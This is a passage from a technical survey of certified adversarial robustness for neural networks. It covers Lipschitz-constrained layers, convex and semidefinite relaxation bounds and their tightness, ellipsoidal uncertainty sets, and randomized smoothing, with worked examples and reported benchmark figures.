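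Slope restriction says that hᵢ(θᵀδ)ᵢ ≥ hᵢ², so g·(θᵀδ) is at least g·Dg. The squared length is therefore at most

‖δ‖² − 4g·(D − θᵀθ)g.

Each diagonal entry of D − θᵀθ is at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, which makes the matrix positive semidefinite. The change in the layer's output is therefore never larger than the change in its input. The proof has the same structure as LipSDP's, but the multipliers come from D, which is given by a formula, so no solver is needed. For a single number x with θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·max(0, x) = −|x|, which norm-limited ReLU layers cannot do. The Sandwich layer of Wang and Manchester, also from 2023, takes the matrices on both sides of the activation from a single Cayley transform.

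A small Lipschitz constant gives useful certificates only if the margins are large enough. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 erased it. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24, which requires a margin of only about 0.34. Training therefore penalizes any example whose margin is below √2·Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant and ε is the radius to certify.

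### The cost in accuracy

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents the largest networks of this kind so far, with up to two billion parameters. The optimizer moves each weight matrix directly along the set of orthogonal matrices. The networks replace attention and convolution with shifts, which move some of the features to neighbouring positions in the image and leave lengths unchanged. The activation function is the absolute value for part of the features.

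They report these accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent. The radii are Euclidean lengths, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. AOL is an earlier method that rescales each weight matrix using the same row sums as SLL. BRONet builds orthogonal layers from reflections.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
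| SLL | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| BRONet | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, with generated training images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

A radius of 36/255 is small. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each by less than one of the 256 brightness levels. Training for larger radii lowers ordinary accuracy. Among the networks trained without extra data, AOL has the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius and the lowest ordinary accuracy. The network in the last row uses extra images generated by another model, and it also has twice as many parameters. Hu and colleagues found that, without the extra images, making the network larger eventually raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy.

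Constraining the Lipschitz constant lowers accuracy more on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and larger photographs. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reaches 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. When Hu and colleagues trained it for a radius of 1 instead, these figures fell to 41.0% and 22.4%. LiResNet, an earlier network whose training penalizes the product of its blocks' estimated Lipschitz constants, reached 18.8% and 14.2% at that radius. Hu and colleagues give no results for an unconstrained network, but ordinary ImageNet classifiers had passed 80% accuracy by 2019.

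The more elaborate layers do not always need more parameters. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a Sandwich network with 39 million parameters had a certified accuracy of 24.7% at a perturbation radius of 36/255, compared with 23.2% for an SLL network with 1.1 billion. Sandwich networks also had the best average rank for ordinary accuracy in the comparison in *LDLT $\mathcal{L}$-Lipschitz Network* (2025), ahead of that paper's own design.

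Certified figures also depend on correct code. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the published code of GloRo, a method that trains networks against their layer product. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius. A common weakness is the use of power iteration to compute spectral norms. This method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, and its estimate approaches the norm from below. If it stops early, the computed Lipschitz constant is too small and the certified radius too large. For the matrix diag(2, 1) and the starting vector (0.1, 1), the estimates begin 1.01, 1.19, 1.78, while the true norm is 2. Gram iteration, which works on the matrix itself, approaches the norm from above, so it is safe to stop at any time.

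LipNeXt does not need power iteration, but it trains in low-precision arithmetic and updates its matrices with an approximate formula. It restores them to exact orthogonality once per pass through the training data. Each of its 32 blocks uses three orthogonal matrices. If rounding errors made each matrix lengthen vectors by 0.1%, all 96 together could lengthen them by about 10%, and the true safe radius could be 9% smaller than the certified one.

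## How far the certified bound lies from the true worst case, since 2019

A relaxation gives a valid upper bound on the damage however non-convex the network is, but the bound can be too high to prove anything. Suppose a wrong class's score always stays at least 0.1 below the correct class's, so its largest possible lead is −0.1. A bound of −0.05 on that lead certifies the image. A bound of 0.3 is also valid, but it doesn't show whether the image is safe.

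### Why exact verification is hard

Exact verification of a ReLU network means deciding whether any input in the uncertainty set breaks a given limit on the output. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is NP-complete. Running the network on a violating input is enough to confirm the violation, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can determine for every network whether such an input exists.

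Even one hidden layer is enough to make the problem hard. The standard hard problem 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true". Let each input range from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Let the network compute

|2x₁ − 1| + … + |2xₙ − 1|

minus one penalty per condition. The penalty for the condition above is max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₅). Each absolute value is at most 1 and equals 1 only if its input is 0 or 1. For such inputs, a penalty is zero exactly when its condition holds. The output therefore reaches n exactly when some assignment satisfies every condition. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs and each penalty takes one, so a verifier that always found the largest output would also solve 3-SAT.

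By 2019, exact verifiers could handle medium-sized networks, but the time they needed depended heavily on how the network was trained, as Salman, Yang and colleagues report in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019).

### The convex relaxation barrier

Most fast verifiers replace each ReLU with linear bounds. For a single neuron whose input x can be positive or negative, the tightest linear bounds on the output z form a triangle, with the chord as the upper bound and z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x as the lower bounds. Fast methods usually use looser bounds, for example by keeping only one of the two lower bounds. Salman and colleagues studied how much tighter the certified bounds would be with the full triangle for every such neuron.

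They therefore computed the best bound that any method of this type can reach. Working from the first layer to the last, they solved two linear programs (LPs) for every hidden neuron to find the tightest limits on its input, then one more for each wrong class. Their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

One set of experiments covered nine MNIST networks. One had ordinary training and was tested at three radii, while the other eight were each tested only at the radius used in their training. The table gives results for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, as percentages of test images. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case error rate, and the two LP columns give upper bounds. The exact search had a time limit of one hour, so it sometimes gives only a range for this rate.

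| Training | Change per pixel | Attack | Exact search | Best LP | Fast LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.1 | 10.2 to 13.5 | 26.4 | 35.1 |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4 | 20.4 to 48.7 | 65.7 | 75.9 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 15.9 | 16.3 to 34.4 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| LP certificate | 0.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 18.3 |
| LP certificate | 0.3 | 57.3 | 59.9 | 60.2 | 66.9 |

For the adversarially trained network, the exact search proves that the true error rate is at most 34.4%, so at least 27 percentage points of the best LP's 61.6% bound come from the relaxation. Removing the shortcuts improves the bound by only about ten points.

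Salman and colleagues also compared the largest radius they could certify with the radius of the smallest successful attack, on ten images from each dataset. The attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one for MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times on CIFAR-10. The true safe radius lies between the two values, so these factors may overstate the gap between the certified radius and the true one.

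Salman and colleagues prove that verifiers that use multipliers on the original non-convex problem get no better bound than the triangle gives. These verifiers attach a multiplier to each equation z = max(0, x) and then optimize each neuron separately. For fixed multipliers, the objective is linear in (x, z). A linear function has the same maximum over a curve as over the smallest convex set containing the curve, so the method effectively replaces the ReLU with the triangle. The theorem also covers the hyperbolic tangent and other common activation functions.

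The barrier applies to methods that treat each neuron separately, so it does not limit the semidefinite program (SDP) of Raghunathan and colleagues, whose matrix contains products of different neurons. In the earlier example, z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) on the square, and the true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2. The SDP gives an upper bound of 2.41, but no choice of multipliers for separate neurons can prove a bound below 3.

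An LP can also pass the barrier if it relaxes a neuron's incoming sum and its ReLU together. The triangle depends only on the sum x₁ + x₂, whereas this tighter relaxation uses the limits on each input. In the example, it includes the inequalities

z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂.

Each side of the first inequality is convex or linear in the inputs, so checking it at the four corners of the square proves it. The second follows by symmetry. Adding them gives the bound z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2, which is exact. A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, so a verifier has to select useful ones. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses a relaxation of this kind, without constraints that link several neurons, and reports that its fast propagation method outperforms the strongest possible method limited by the barrier.

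The barrier matters less when training keeps the relaxation tight. For the networks in the last two rows of the table, the best LP bound is within three percentage points of the exact error rate. Salman and colleagues also cite Gowal and colleagues, who achieved the best verified accuracy of the time by training networks with interval arithmetic, even though it usually gives looser bounds.

### A gap at a single neuron

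The basic SDP relaxation can be looser than the triangle relaxation even for a single neuron. The following example is an original calculation, not a published result. Let the input x lie within ρ of a negative centre c, and let z = max(0, x). The largest value of z is ρ − |c| if the neuron can switch on (ρ > |c|), and zero otherwise.

As before, vectors X and Z replace x and z. Let a be the projection of X on the unit vector e. The projection of Z is then at most ½(a + ‖X‖), and the input constraint limits ‖X‖² to ρ² − c² − 2|c|a. The bound is therefore the largest value of

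½(a + √(ρ² − c² − 2|c|a)).

For ρ < 2|c|, the maximum occurs where the square root equals |c|, and its value is

ρ²/(4|c|).

With c = −0.8 and ρ = 1, the input ranges from −1.8 to 0.2. The true maximum is 0.2, but the SDP gives 0.3125. The relaxation attains this value with a vector X of length 0.8 whose projection is −0.175. No real input corresponds to this vector, because an input of size 0.8 would have a projection of 0.8 or −0.8.

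Multipliers of 0.3125 for the input constraint and 1.25 for the ReLU equation prove the bound:

0.3125 − z = 0.3125(1 − (x + 0.8)²) + 1.25(zx − z²) + 0.3125(x + 0.8 − 2z)².

The terms on the right have the same signs as in the earlier one-neuron proof, so the bound is sound. However, no multipliers for these constraints can give a smaller bound. If the safe limit for the output were 0.25, the neuron would be safe, but the SDP would fail to certify it.

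The gap is largest when ρ = |c|. At that radius, every allowed input leaves the neuron off or exactly at its threshold, yet the bound is |c|/4. The gap shrinks as ρ increases further and disappears at ρ = 2|c|.

The chord constraint, z ≤ 0.1(x + 1.8) for inputs from −1.8 to 0.2, removes the gap. Since x is at most 0.2, z is also at most 0.2. At the relaxation's optimum, where the projection of X is −0.175, the chord limits the output to 0.1625.

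### When the semidefinite relaxation is tight

As in the disc example, the relaxation is tight when every vector in its solution lies along e. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* uses this condition, called *collinearity*, to analyse a different version of the attack problem. This version minimises the size of the input change, rather than fixing it, while requiring the activations to come within a distance τ of a target.

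Take a single neuron that starts at a negative input x̂ and has a target output of 1, with τ < 1. In the relaxation, the vectors X that bring Z close enough to the target satisfy

‖X − 2e‖ − ‖X‖ ≤ 2τ.

The boundary of this region is one branch of a hyperbola. The point x̂e lies on the hyperbola's axis, and the relaxation minimizes the distance from x̂e to the region. If the closest point is the tip of the branch, it also lies on the axis and represents a real input. But if x̂e is farther from the tip than the curve's radius of curvature there, the closest points lie off the axis, one on each side, and the relaxation is loose. This happens for τ between 1/(1 + |x̂|) and 1.

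For example, let x̂ = −1 and τ = 0.75. A real input has to rise to 0.25, a change of 1.25. The relaxation allows vectors at a distance of only 1.15, which is a safe lower bound on the size of a successful attack but about 8% too low. For τ = 0.4 the relaxation is exact.

For a whole hidden layer with weights W, the paper proves tightness if the target activations are positive and large enough compared with τ, and the neurons' starting inputs are not too far from those targets. If the rows of W are perpendicular and have length 1, τ must be less than a quarter of the smallest target activation. The condition uses the inverse of WWᵀ, so the layer cannot have more neurons than inputs.

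These results do not carry over directly to certifying a classification. They assume a ball of activations around a target, but the activations for which a wrong class outscores the correct one form a half-space. Larger and larger balls inside the half-space can approximate it, but the condition on τ eventually fails. For a ball of moderate size, a tight relaxation gives a real input that the network misclassifies. The size of this attack is an upper bound on the smallest harmful change, whereas a certificate needs a lower bound.

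The paper guarantees tightness for networks with several hidden layers only in the trivial case where the original input already meets the target. In the tests on random networks, DeepSDP's bounds were likewise much closer to the exact maximum with one hidden layer than with two.

Azuma and colleagues studied the tightness of DeepSDP, which bounds the output for a fixed set of inputs. For a single neuron, they proved that the bound is exact if the neuron's input at the centre of the set is nonnegative. This agrees with the calculation above, in which the gap appears only for a negative centre. For a box of inputs, they reduced the question to the single-neuron case, but only if each neuron receives exactly one input.

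The April 2025 version of their paper claims that DeepSDP is always tight for ellipsoidal inputs and one hidden layer. The single neuron with c = −0.8 and ρ = 1 is a counterexample, because its input interval is a one-dimensional ellipsoid. The proof writes the best input vectors as combinations of e and the activation vectors. It then replaces each activation vector with its projection on e but keeps the coefficients fixed, although they depend on the activation vectors. In the counterexample, the optimal Z has a projection of 0.3125, and replacing Z with 0.3125e would require an input of 0.3125. That input is 1.11 from the centre, outside the allowed interval.

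This error cannot make DeepSDP certify a false bound, unlike the faulty lemma behind LipSDP-Network. But the error could mislead someone who takes a failed certificate as proof that a network is unsafe.

### Adding constraints to the relaxation

The simplest way to tighten the SDP is to add each neuron's chord as a constraint. Batten and colleagues did this in 2021 with a relaxation that they also split into layers, and reported verifying more cases than earlier relaxations did. The chord makes the relaxation exact for a single neuron, but it does not help in the two-neuron example because the vectors that attain 2.41 already satisfy both chord constraints.

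Ma and Sojoudi proposed adding *non-convex cuts* in 2020. The missing requirement, that each vector be no longer than its projection on e, is non-convex. Their method approximates it by dividing the possible values into cases, and the gap shrinks as the number of cuts grows. For the single neuron, splitting the interval from −1.8 to 0.2 at zero gives a basic SDP bound of 0.2 on the right-hand part and 0.225 on the left-hand part, where the neuron is always off. Splitting the left-hand part again at −0.9 lowers its bound to 0.1125, so the overall bound is exactly 0.2. In a large network, however, the number of cases can grow exponentially.

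One can also add products of known inequalities. In the single-neuron example, z ≥ 0 and 0.2 − x ≥ 0, so their product is nonnegative too. This one extra constraint gives an exact proof:

0.2 − z = 5z(0.2 − x) + 5(zx − z²) + 5(z − 0.2)².

Unlike the chord, such products can link different neurons. Their number grows with the square of the number of neurons, so it remains to choose which ones to include.

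Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, start with the triangles and add variables only for selected products, such as an input times an activation. Inequalities of the kind just described limit each new variable. They require only selected 2-by-2 blocks of the matrix of products, rather than the whole matrix, to be positive semidefinite, which makes the problem a second-order cone program (SOCP). For a 2-by-2 block, this means that the square of a product is at most the product of the two squares.

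If all three relaxations use the same linear constraints, the SDP bound is at least as tight as the SOCP bound, which is at least as tight as the LP bound. Without chords, the basic SDP can be looser than the LP. For the single neuron, it gives 0.3125, while the LP gives 0.2. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Maleki and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than with the LP. Their results are competitive with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines bound propagation with a search over cases. They also apply relaxations in sequence, using a tighter one only for wrong classes that the faster ones could not rule out. On a fully connected MNIST network, this sequence certified as many images as the SDP.

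At the other extreme, a relaxation can include every product. *(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) builds on an exact formulation by Brown and colleagues, which describes each ReLU by two nonnegative numbers, the output z and the difference n = z − x, with zn = 0. The formulation also expresses the limits on the inputs as nonnegative numbers. The relaxation's matrix G contains the product of every pair of these numbers, and Brown and colleagues require G to be *completely positive*, which means G = BBᵀ for some matrix B with no negative entries.

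Requiring every entry of B to be nonnegative makes the formulation exact. The entry of G for zn is a sum of products, one from each column of B. The sum is zero and none of the products is negative, so each product is zero. Every column therefore satisfies the ReLU equation on its own and, after rescaling, describes a real state of the network. G represents a weighted average of these states, so a linear function of G cannot exceed its largest value among them. In an ordinary SDP, B can have negative entries, so positive and negative products can cancel without any column describing a real state.

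The completely positive problem is convex, but even checking whether a given matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. The convex reformulation removes the looseness without making the problem easier to solve. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a *doubly nonnegative* relaxation, which is again an SDP and requires only that G be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries.

The two-neuron example on the square makes it possible to compare these methods by direct calculation:

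| Relaxation | Upper bound on z₁ + z₂ |
|---|---|
| Separate triangles (LP) | 3 |
| Triangles and products of inputs with activations (SOCP) | 2√2 ≈ 2.83 |
| Basic SDP, with or without chords | 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41 |
| Doubly nonnegative | √10 − 1 ≈ 2.16 |
| Incoming sum and ReLU relaxed together (LP) | 2 |
| True maximum | 2 |

The last relaxation in the table is exact here, although it is only an LP. It suits this example because the inputs form a box and the network has only one hidden layer. If the inputs formed a Euclidean ball instead, the LP wouldn't use the ball's shape, but the basic SDP was already exact for the ball in this example.

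Zhang and colleagues tested the doubly nonnegative relaxation on small networks with random weights and two inputs, using 100 networks of each size. The basic SDP became looser as the networks grew wider or deeper, but the doubly nonnegative relaxation matched the exact answer in all but two cases. A faster low-rank method that they also tested found the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on network size. In Brown and colleagues' earlier tests, leaving out the nonnegativity constraints produced relative errors of 10² to 10⁴.

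These results are stronger evidence about small problems than about practical classifiers. An exact search can find the true worst case for networks of this size anyway, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation remains tight for larger, trained networks.

### Two sources of looseness in bound propagation

Larger networks usually require bound propagation. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the looseness of bound propagation into two parts. *Geometric loss* comes from replacing the set of values that can reach a layer with a larger, simpler set. *Functional loss* comes from choosing poor linear bounds for the ReLUs over that simpler set.

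The standard method, α-CROWN, encloses the values in a box. Its linear bounds are as tight as possible for a box, so all its looseness within a layer is geometric. *SDP-CROWN* reduces this loss by intersecting the box with an ellipsoid aligned with the coordinate axes. But multiplying by a weight matrix usually tilts an ellipsoid. Suppose the input (x₁, x₂) lies in the unit disc and the next layer receives x₁ + 0.1x₂ and x₁ − 0.1x₂. These values fill a thin ellipse along the diagonal, with half-widths of 1.41 and 0.14. *SDP-CROWN* encloses this ellipse in a circle of radius 1.41, which is ten times too wide in the narrow direction. *SDP-CROWN* also fixes the slopes of its linear bounds in advance, which causes functional loss.

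The new method keeps the tilted ellipse and also optimizes the slopes. For an ellipsoid of inputs, it describes the values entering the first layer exactly, and any errors in its description of later layers' inputs come from earlier layers. It replaces a large positive semidefinite constraint with a stricter condition that is easier to check. After rescaling, each diagonal entry of the matrix must be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The resulting bounds are still valid, but some are looser than those from the SDP.

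Chiu and colleagues tested five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks whose training had not limited their Lipschitz constants. Verified accuracy rose by 17% to 57.5% compared with the best existing methods, and by 27% to 63.5% when they also divided the problem into cases. Gains this large imply that many of the images the earlier methods could not certify were safe.

### Smooth networks and small radii

For networks with smooth activation functions, one can sometimes find the exact worst case without any relaxation of the neurons. The approach uses the Lagrangian relaxation that Diehl describes for nonlinear engineering problems. Let F(δ) be the damage caused by an input change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ, and suppose that no eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of F ever exceeds M. For any λ ≥ M, the function

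F(δ) − (λ/2)‖δ‖²

is concave, so gradient ascent finds its global maximum. Adding λρ²/2 to that maximum gives Diehl's upper bound on the damage within the ball.

If the maximizer δ* has length exactly ρ, the bound is attained and F(δ*) is the true worst case. No other δ in the ball has a larger penalty than δ*, so if one caused more damage, its penalized value would also be higher, and δ* would not be the maximizer.

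Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018) trained models against an attacker who is penalized for moving an input, with a penalty large enough to make the attacker's maximization problem concave. Their guarantee bounds the average loss when the data distribution shifts by a limited amount, not the loss on each input. Singla and Feizi (2020) bounded the curvature of networks with smooth activations and used the bounds to certify individual inputs. They also trained networks to keep these bounds small.

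The method is exact only for small radii. At the maximizer δ*, the slope of F must equal the slope of the penalty, so ‖∇F(δ*)‖ = λρ. Since λ must be at least M, the method can be exact only when ρ ≤ ‖∇F(δ*)‖/M. For a single neuron F(δ) = tanh(δ), M is about 0.77, and the bound is exact for radii up to about 0.76. For ρ = 2, the true maximum is 0.96, but the best bound is 1.96. This bound is still sound, but it is looser than the bound of 1 that holds for tanh at any input.

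The exact value of M is hard to compute for a network with many neurons. With one hidden layer, the matrix of second derivatives of F is a sum of one matrix per neuron, and its largest eigenvalue depends on which neurons have high curvature at the same input. A safe estimate of M has to allow for combinations of high-curvature neurons that may never occur, which shrinks the radius further.

ReLU networks have no finite M because the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. The smooth function log(1 + e^(βx))/β can replace the ReLU and approaches it as β grows, but its curvature reaches β/4, so a closer approximation reduces the radius for which the method is exact. For β = 100, a single such neuron has M = 25 and a slope of at most 1, so the answer can be exact only for radii up to 0.04.

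## Describing structured input changes with ellipsoids, since 2019

Even an exact worst-case bound applies only to the uncertainty set used to compute it. Tests of neural-network verifiers mostly use boxes or balls around an image, but few real disturbances have either shape. An ellipsoid fits some disturbances exactly, but for others it encloses so many unrealistic inputs that no useful network could pass the check.

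### Turning an ellipsoid into a ball

Suppose a network's first layer computes Wx + b, and the input is x = c + Pu with ‖u‖ ≤ 1. Then

Wx + b = (WP)u + (Wc + b).

An ellipsoid can be written as the set of points Pu + c, with u in the unit ball. If a network's first layer computes Wx + b, replacing its weights with WP and its bias with Wc + b gives a network that produces the same outputs over the unit ball as the original does over the ellipsoid. Any verifier for Euclidean balls can check the new network, and the substitution introduces no approximation error. P can have fewer columns than rows, so if a 784-pixel image can change in only five directions, u has five entries. DeepSDP accepts an ellipsoid directly, and the bound in *SDP-CROWN* extends to ellipsoids.

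The simplest use of an ellipsoid is for features on different scales. If a model takes a person's height in metres and weight in kilograms, a ball of radius 1 allows an implausible error of one metre in height but only one kilogram in weight. A diagonal P with entries 0.01 and 2 allows errors of one centimetre in height and two kilograms in weight.

Correlated noise is better described by a tilted ellipsoid. Suppose two thermometers share a random drift with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and each adds an independent error of 0.1 degrees. The one-standard-deviation ellipse has a half-width of 1.42 degrees along (1, 1) but only 0.1 degrees along (1, −1), because the drift cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other. For a model that outputs the difference between the readings, the worst change is 0.14 degrees over this ellipse and 2 degrees over the smallest disc that contains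 it.

A flat ellipsoid that extends in only two directions can describe changes in an image's contrast and brightness, as long as no pixel reaches its limit of black or white. A change in contrast adds a multiple of the image itself, and a change in brightness adds the same number to every pixel.

The substitution has to come before the sensitivity bound. For the linear function with w = (3, 4) and half-widths of 1 and 0.5, multiplying the Lipschitz constant, 5, by the largest half-width, 1, gives a bound of 5. The Lipschitz constant with respect to u is 3.61, which is the exact worst case. A network with orthogonal layers doesn't automatically get a tighter bound from the substitution. Its first matrix becomes WP, whose norm is the largest half-width, so the product of the layer norms doesn't reflect the narrower directions. Training the network on P⁻¹x instead of x would solve this.

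### Fitting the ellipsoid

An engineer with recordings of a disturbance can fit an ellipsoid to them by estimating the covariance, or by computing the smallest ellipsoid that contains every recorded change, which is a convex problem. Either ellipsoid can be too small. With 100 recordings of the noise in a 784-pixel image, the estimated covariance matrix has rank at most 99, so the ellipsoid has zero width in at least 685 directions. Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix gives it some width there, but the recordings don't determine how much.

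Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no ellipsoid contains all of it. The confidence ellipsoids of Fazlyab and colleagues instead contain the input with probability p, and their radius grows with the input's dimension, n. For Gaussian inputs and p = 95%, the radius rises from 2.45 standard deviations in two dimensions to about 29 in 784. If only the mean and covariance are known, the radius is √(n/(1 − p)), or 125 in 784 dimensions. A linear score of a Gaussian input exceeds its mean by more than 1.64 standard deviations only 5% of the time, but a guarantee over even the Gaussian ellipsoid in 784 dimensions must cover changes almost 18 times larger.

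Fazlyab and colleagues also consider the reverse problem of finding the largest p for which every output from the ellipsoid is safe. This gives a lower bound on the probability of safety, but it can be very loose. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal numbers, and the output is the first input, which must not exceed 2. The output is safe with probability 97.7%. The largest ball of safe inputs around the mean has radius 2, and it contains 86% of the probability with two inputs but only 5% with ten. Someone who knew that the other nine inputs had no effect could extend the ellipsoid without limit in those directions, but in a trained network most inputs have some effect. The numerical test by Fazlyab and colleagues had two inputs, where the bound is only modestly loose.

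### Ellipsoids in a control loop

In a system with a neural controller f, the next state is often Ax + Bf(x), where x is the current state. One can bound the state over time by computing an ellipsoid that contains every possible next state, then using that ellipsoid as the starting set for the following step.

Ellipsoids have an advantage over boxes here because a linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid, which adds no enclosure error. A rotated square has to be enclosed in a larger upright one. If each step rotates the state by 45 degrees, each new square is √2 times as wide as the last. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the square enclosing it is 16 times as wide.

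The controller introduces errors because the true set of next states is generally not an ellipsoid, and relaxing the network may enlarge the set further. Each step starts from the enlarged set, so the errors multiply. If every step overstates the width by 5%, the ellipsoid is more than 11 times too wide after 50 steps. A system that contracts quickly can offset this, because it shrinks the error along with the state.

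The outcome depends heavily on whether the calculation keeps track of the connection between the state and the controller's response. Let the next state be x + f(x), and let

f(x) = ½max(0, −x) − ½max(0, x).

This equals −x/2, so the state halves at every step. Suppose x lies between −r and r. If we bound the controller's output separately, as any number between −r/2 and r/2, the next state can be as large as 1.5r. After ten steps from r = 1, this bound is about 58, while the true limit is 0.001. Slope restriction, applied to x and the two neurons in one quadratic inequality, proves that the state never grows, but can't prove that it shrinks, because it allows both neurons to stay off.

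Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, avoid the step-by-step calculation. They look for a single quadratic function V that is zero at the system's resting state x* and positive elsewhere, with

V(next state) ≤ ρV(x)

for some ρ < 1 and every x in a region around x*. The state then never leaves an ellipsoid V(x) ≤ r that lies inside this region, and it converges to x*. One SDP covers all future steps, so no errors accumulate. To tighten the relaxation, Hashemi and colleagues first bound each neuron's slope within the region.

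The search would fail for the stable system with the halving controller, because both of its neurons switch at the resting state.

### Rotations, lighting and words

Some changes trace out curves in the space of images. Take a black image with a single white dot, one pixel in size. Moving the dot to any other pixel changes two entries by 1, so the new image is √2 away from the original. A ball around the original that contains the shifted images also contains the all-black image, which is 1 away. If a dot in another position belongs to a different class, the ball around that image contains the all-black image too, so no classifier can keep its label constant over both balls.

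A flatter ellipsoid may exclude the black image, but because it is still convex, it must contain the midpoint between the two images, a picture with two grey dots that no shift produces. Rotations cause the same problem. A rotation of only about six degrees moves a thin stroke by a whole pixel if the stroke is ten pixels from the centre.

Lighting changes are easier to describe when several lamps stay in place and only their strength varies. Their contributions to the image then add up, so a flat ellipsoid with one direction per lamp fits well until the camera saturates. A moving lamp shifts the edges of shadows, which is as hard to describe as the moving dot.

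Word substitutions form a discrete set. A language model represents each word as a vector, and few points between two word vectors correspond to any word. A sentence of 20 words with four alternatives for each has about 95 trillion variants. If every alternative is at distance 1 from the original word, a ball around the sentence must have a radius of √20, or about 4.5, to contain every variant. That ball also lets a single word's vector move by 4.5, much farther than any allowed alternative. Using a separate ball for each word is tighter but requires 20 quadratic constraints instead of one.

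A certificate for an enclosing ellipsoid is still sound, but a safe network may fail the check because the ellipsoid also contains changes outside the original set. For example, the box in which each of 784 pixels can change by up to 0.1 has corners at a distance of 0.1 × 28 = 2.8, so the enclosing ball needs a radius of 2.8. Within that ball, any seven pixels can change from black to white.

How much this loosens a bound depends on the model. For a linear score whose weights all have the same size, the ball and the box have the same worst case. The ball's worst case is typically about 25% higher if the weights are random Gaussian, and 28 times as high if the score depends on only one pixel. Verifiers that accept boxes avoid this loss, but certificates based on Euclidean Lipschitz constants cannot.

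### Learned perturbation sets

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, describe curved sets by passing a ball of *latent vectors* z through a *generator* g(z, x). Each latent vector encodes the type and strength of a change, and the generator applies that change to the original image x. They train the generator on pairs of images, such as a photograph and a foggy version of it.

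The uncertainty set consists of all images g(z, x) with

z = μ + diag(σ)u and ‖u‖ ≤ ε,

where another network computes μ and σ from x. The latent vector thus ranges over an ellipsoid, and the change of variables again turns it into a ball. The generator and the classifier together form one larger network with input u, so a verifier for balls applies.

A proof for this network covers only the images that the generator can produce, which may not include the changes that occur in practice. Wong and Kolter prove that if training reaches certain thresholds for a pair, the learned set contains an image close to the recorded one. A proof for the set therefore does not necessarily cover the recorded image itself. Their result also does not extend to new pairs or other kinds of change, so they measure the error on test images. For 12 common corruptions of CIFAR-10 photographs, including blur, snow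 and fog, the mean squared error is 0.005 per colour value, which is a distance of about 4 over all 3,072 values on the scale of the network's inputs.

The choice of ε is also empirical. Wong and Kolter set it to the largest length of u among pairs held out from training, which is 28 for the CIFAR-10 corruptions. A later corruption may need a longer u. The set may also contain images that never occur. Wong and Kolter point out that a small average error does not rule this out, because a function whose average is near zero can still have a very tall, narrow spike. They prefer a set that is too large to one that is too small. A larger set is safer for a guarantee but makes the guarantee harder to prove.

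### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids relaxations altogether. It replaces a classifier f with a *smoothed classifier*, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every input entry and returns the class that f is most likely to choose. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard certificate in 2019. Let p be the probability that f chooses the winning class for the noisy input. If p is greater than one half, the smoothed classifier keeps its label under every input change shorter than

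σΦ⁻¹(p),

where a standard normal number falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

The certificate relies on a Lipschitz bound that holds for every classifier f. If f chooses a class whenever the first input entry, x₁, is below a threshold t, then Φ⁻¹(p) equals (t − x₁)/σ, which changes at a rate of 1/σ as x₁ moves. Φ⁻¹(p) cannot change faster than this for any other classifier. An input change must therefore have a length of at least σΦ⁻¹(p) to reduce p to one half, where Φ⁻¹(p) is zero. The Lipschitz constant depends only on the noise, so the network's non-convexity does not loosen the bound.

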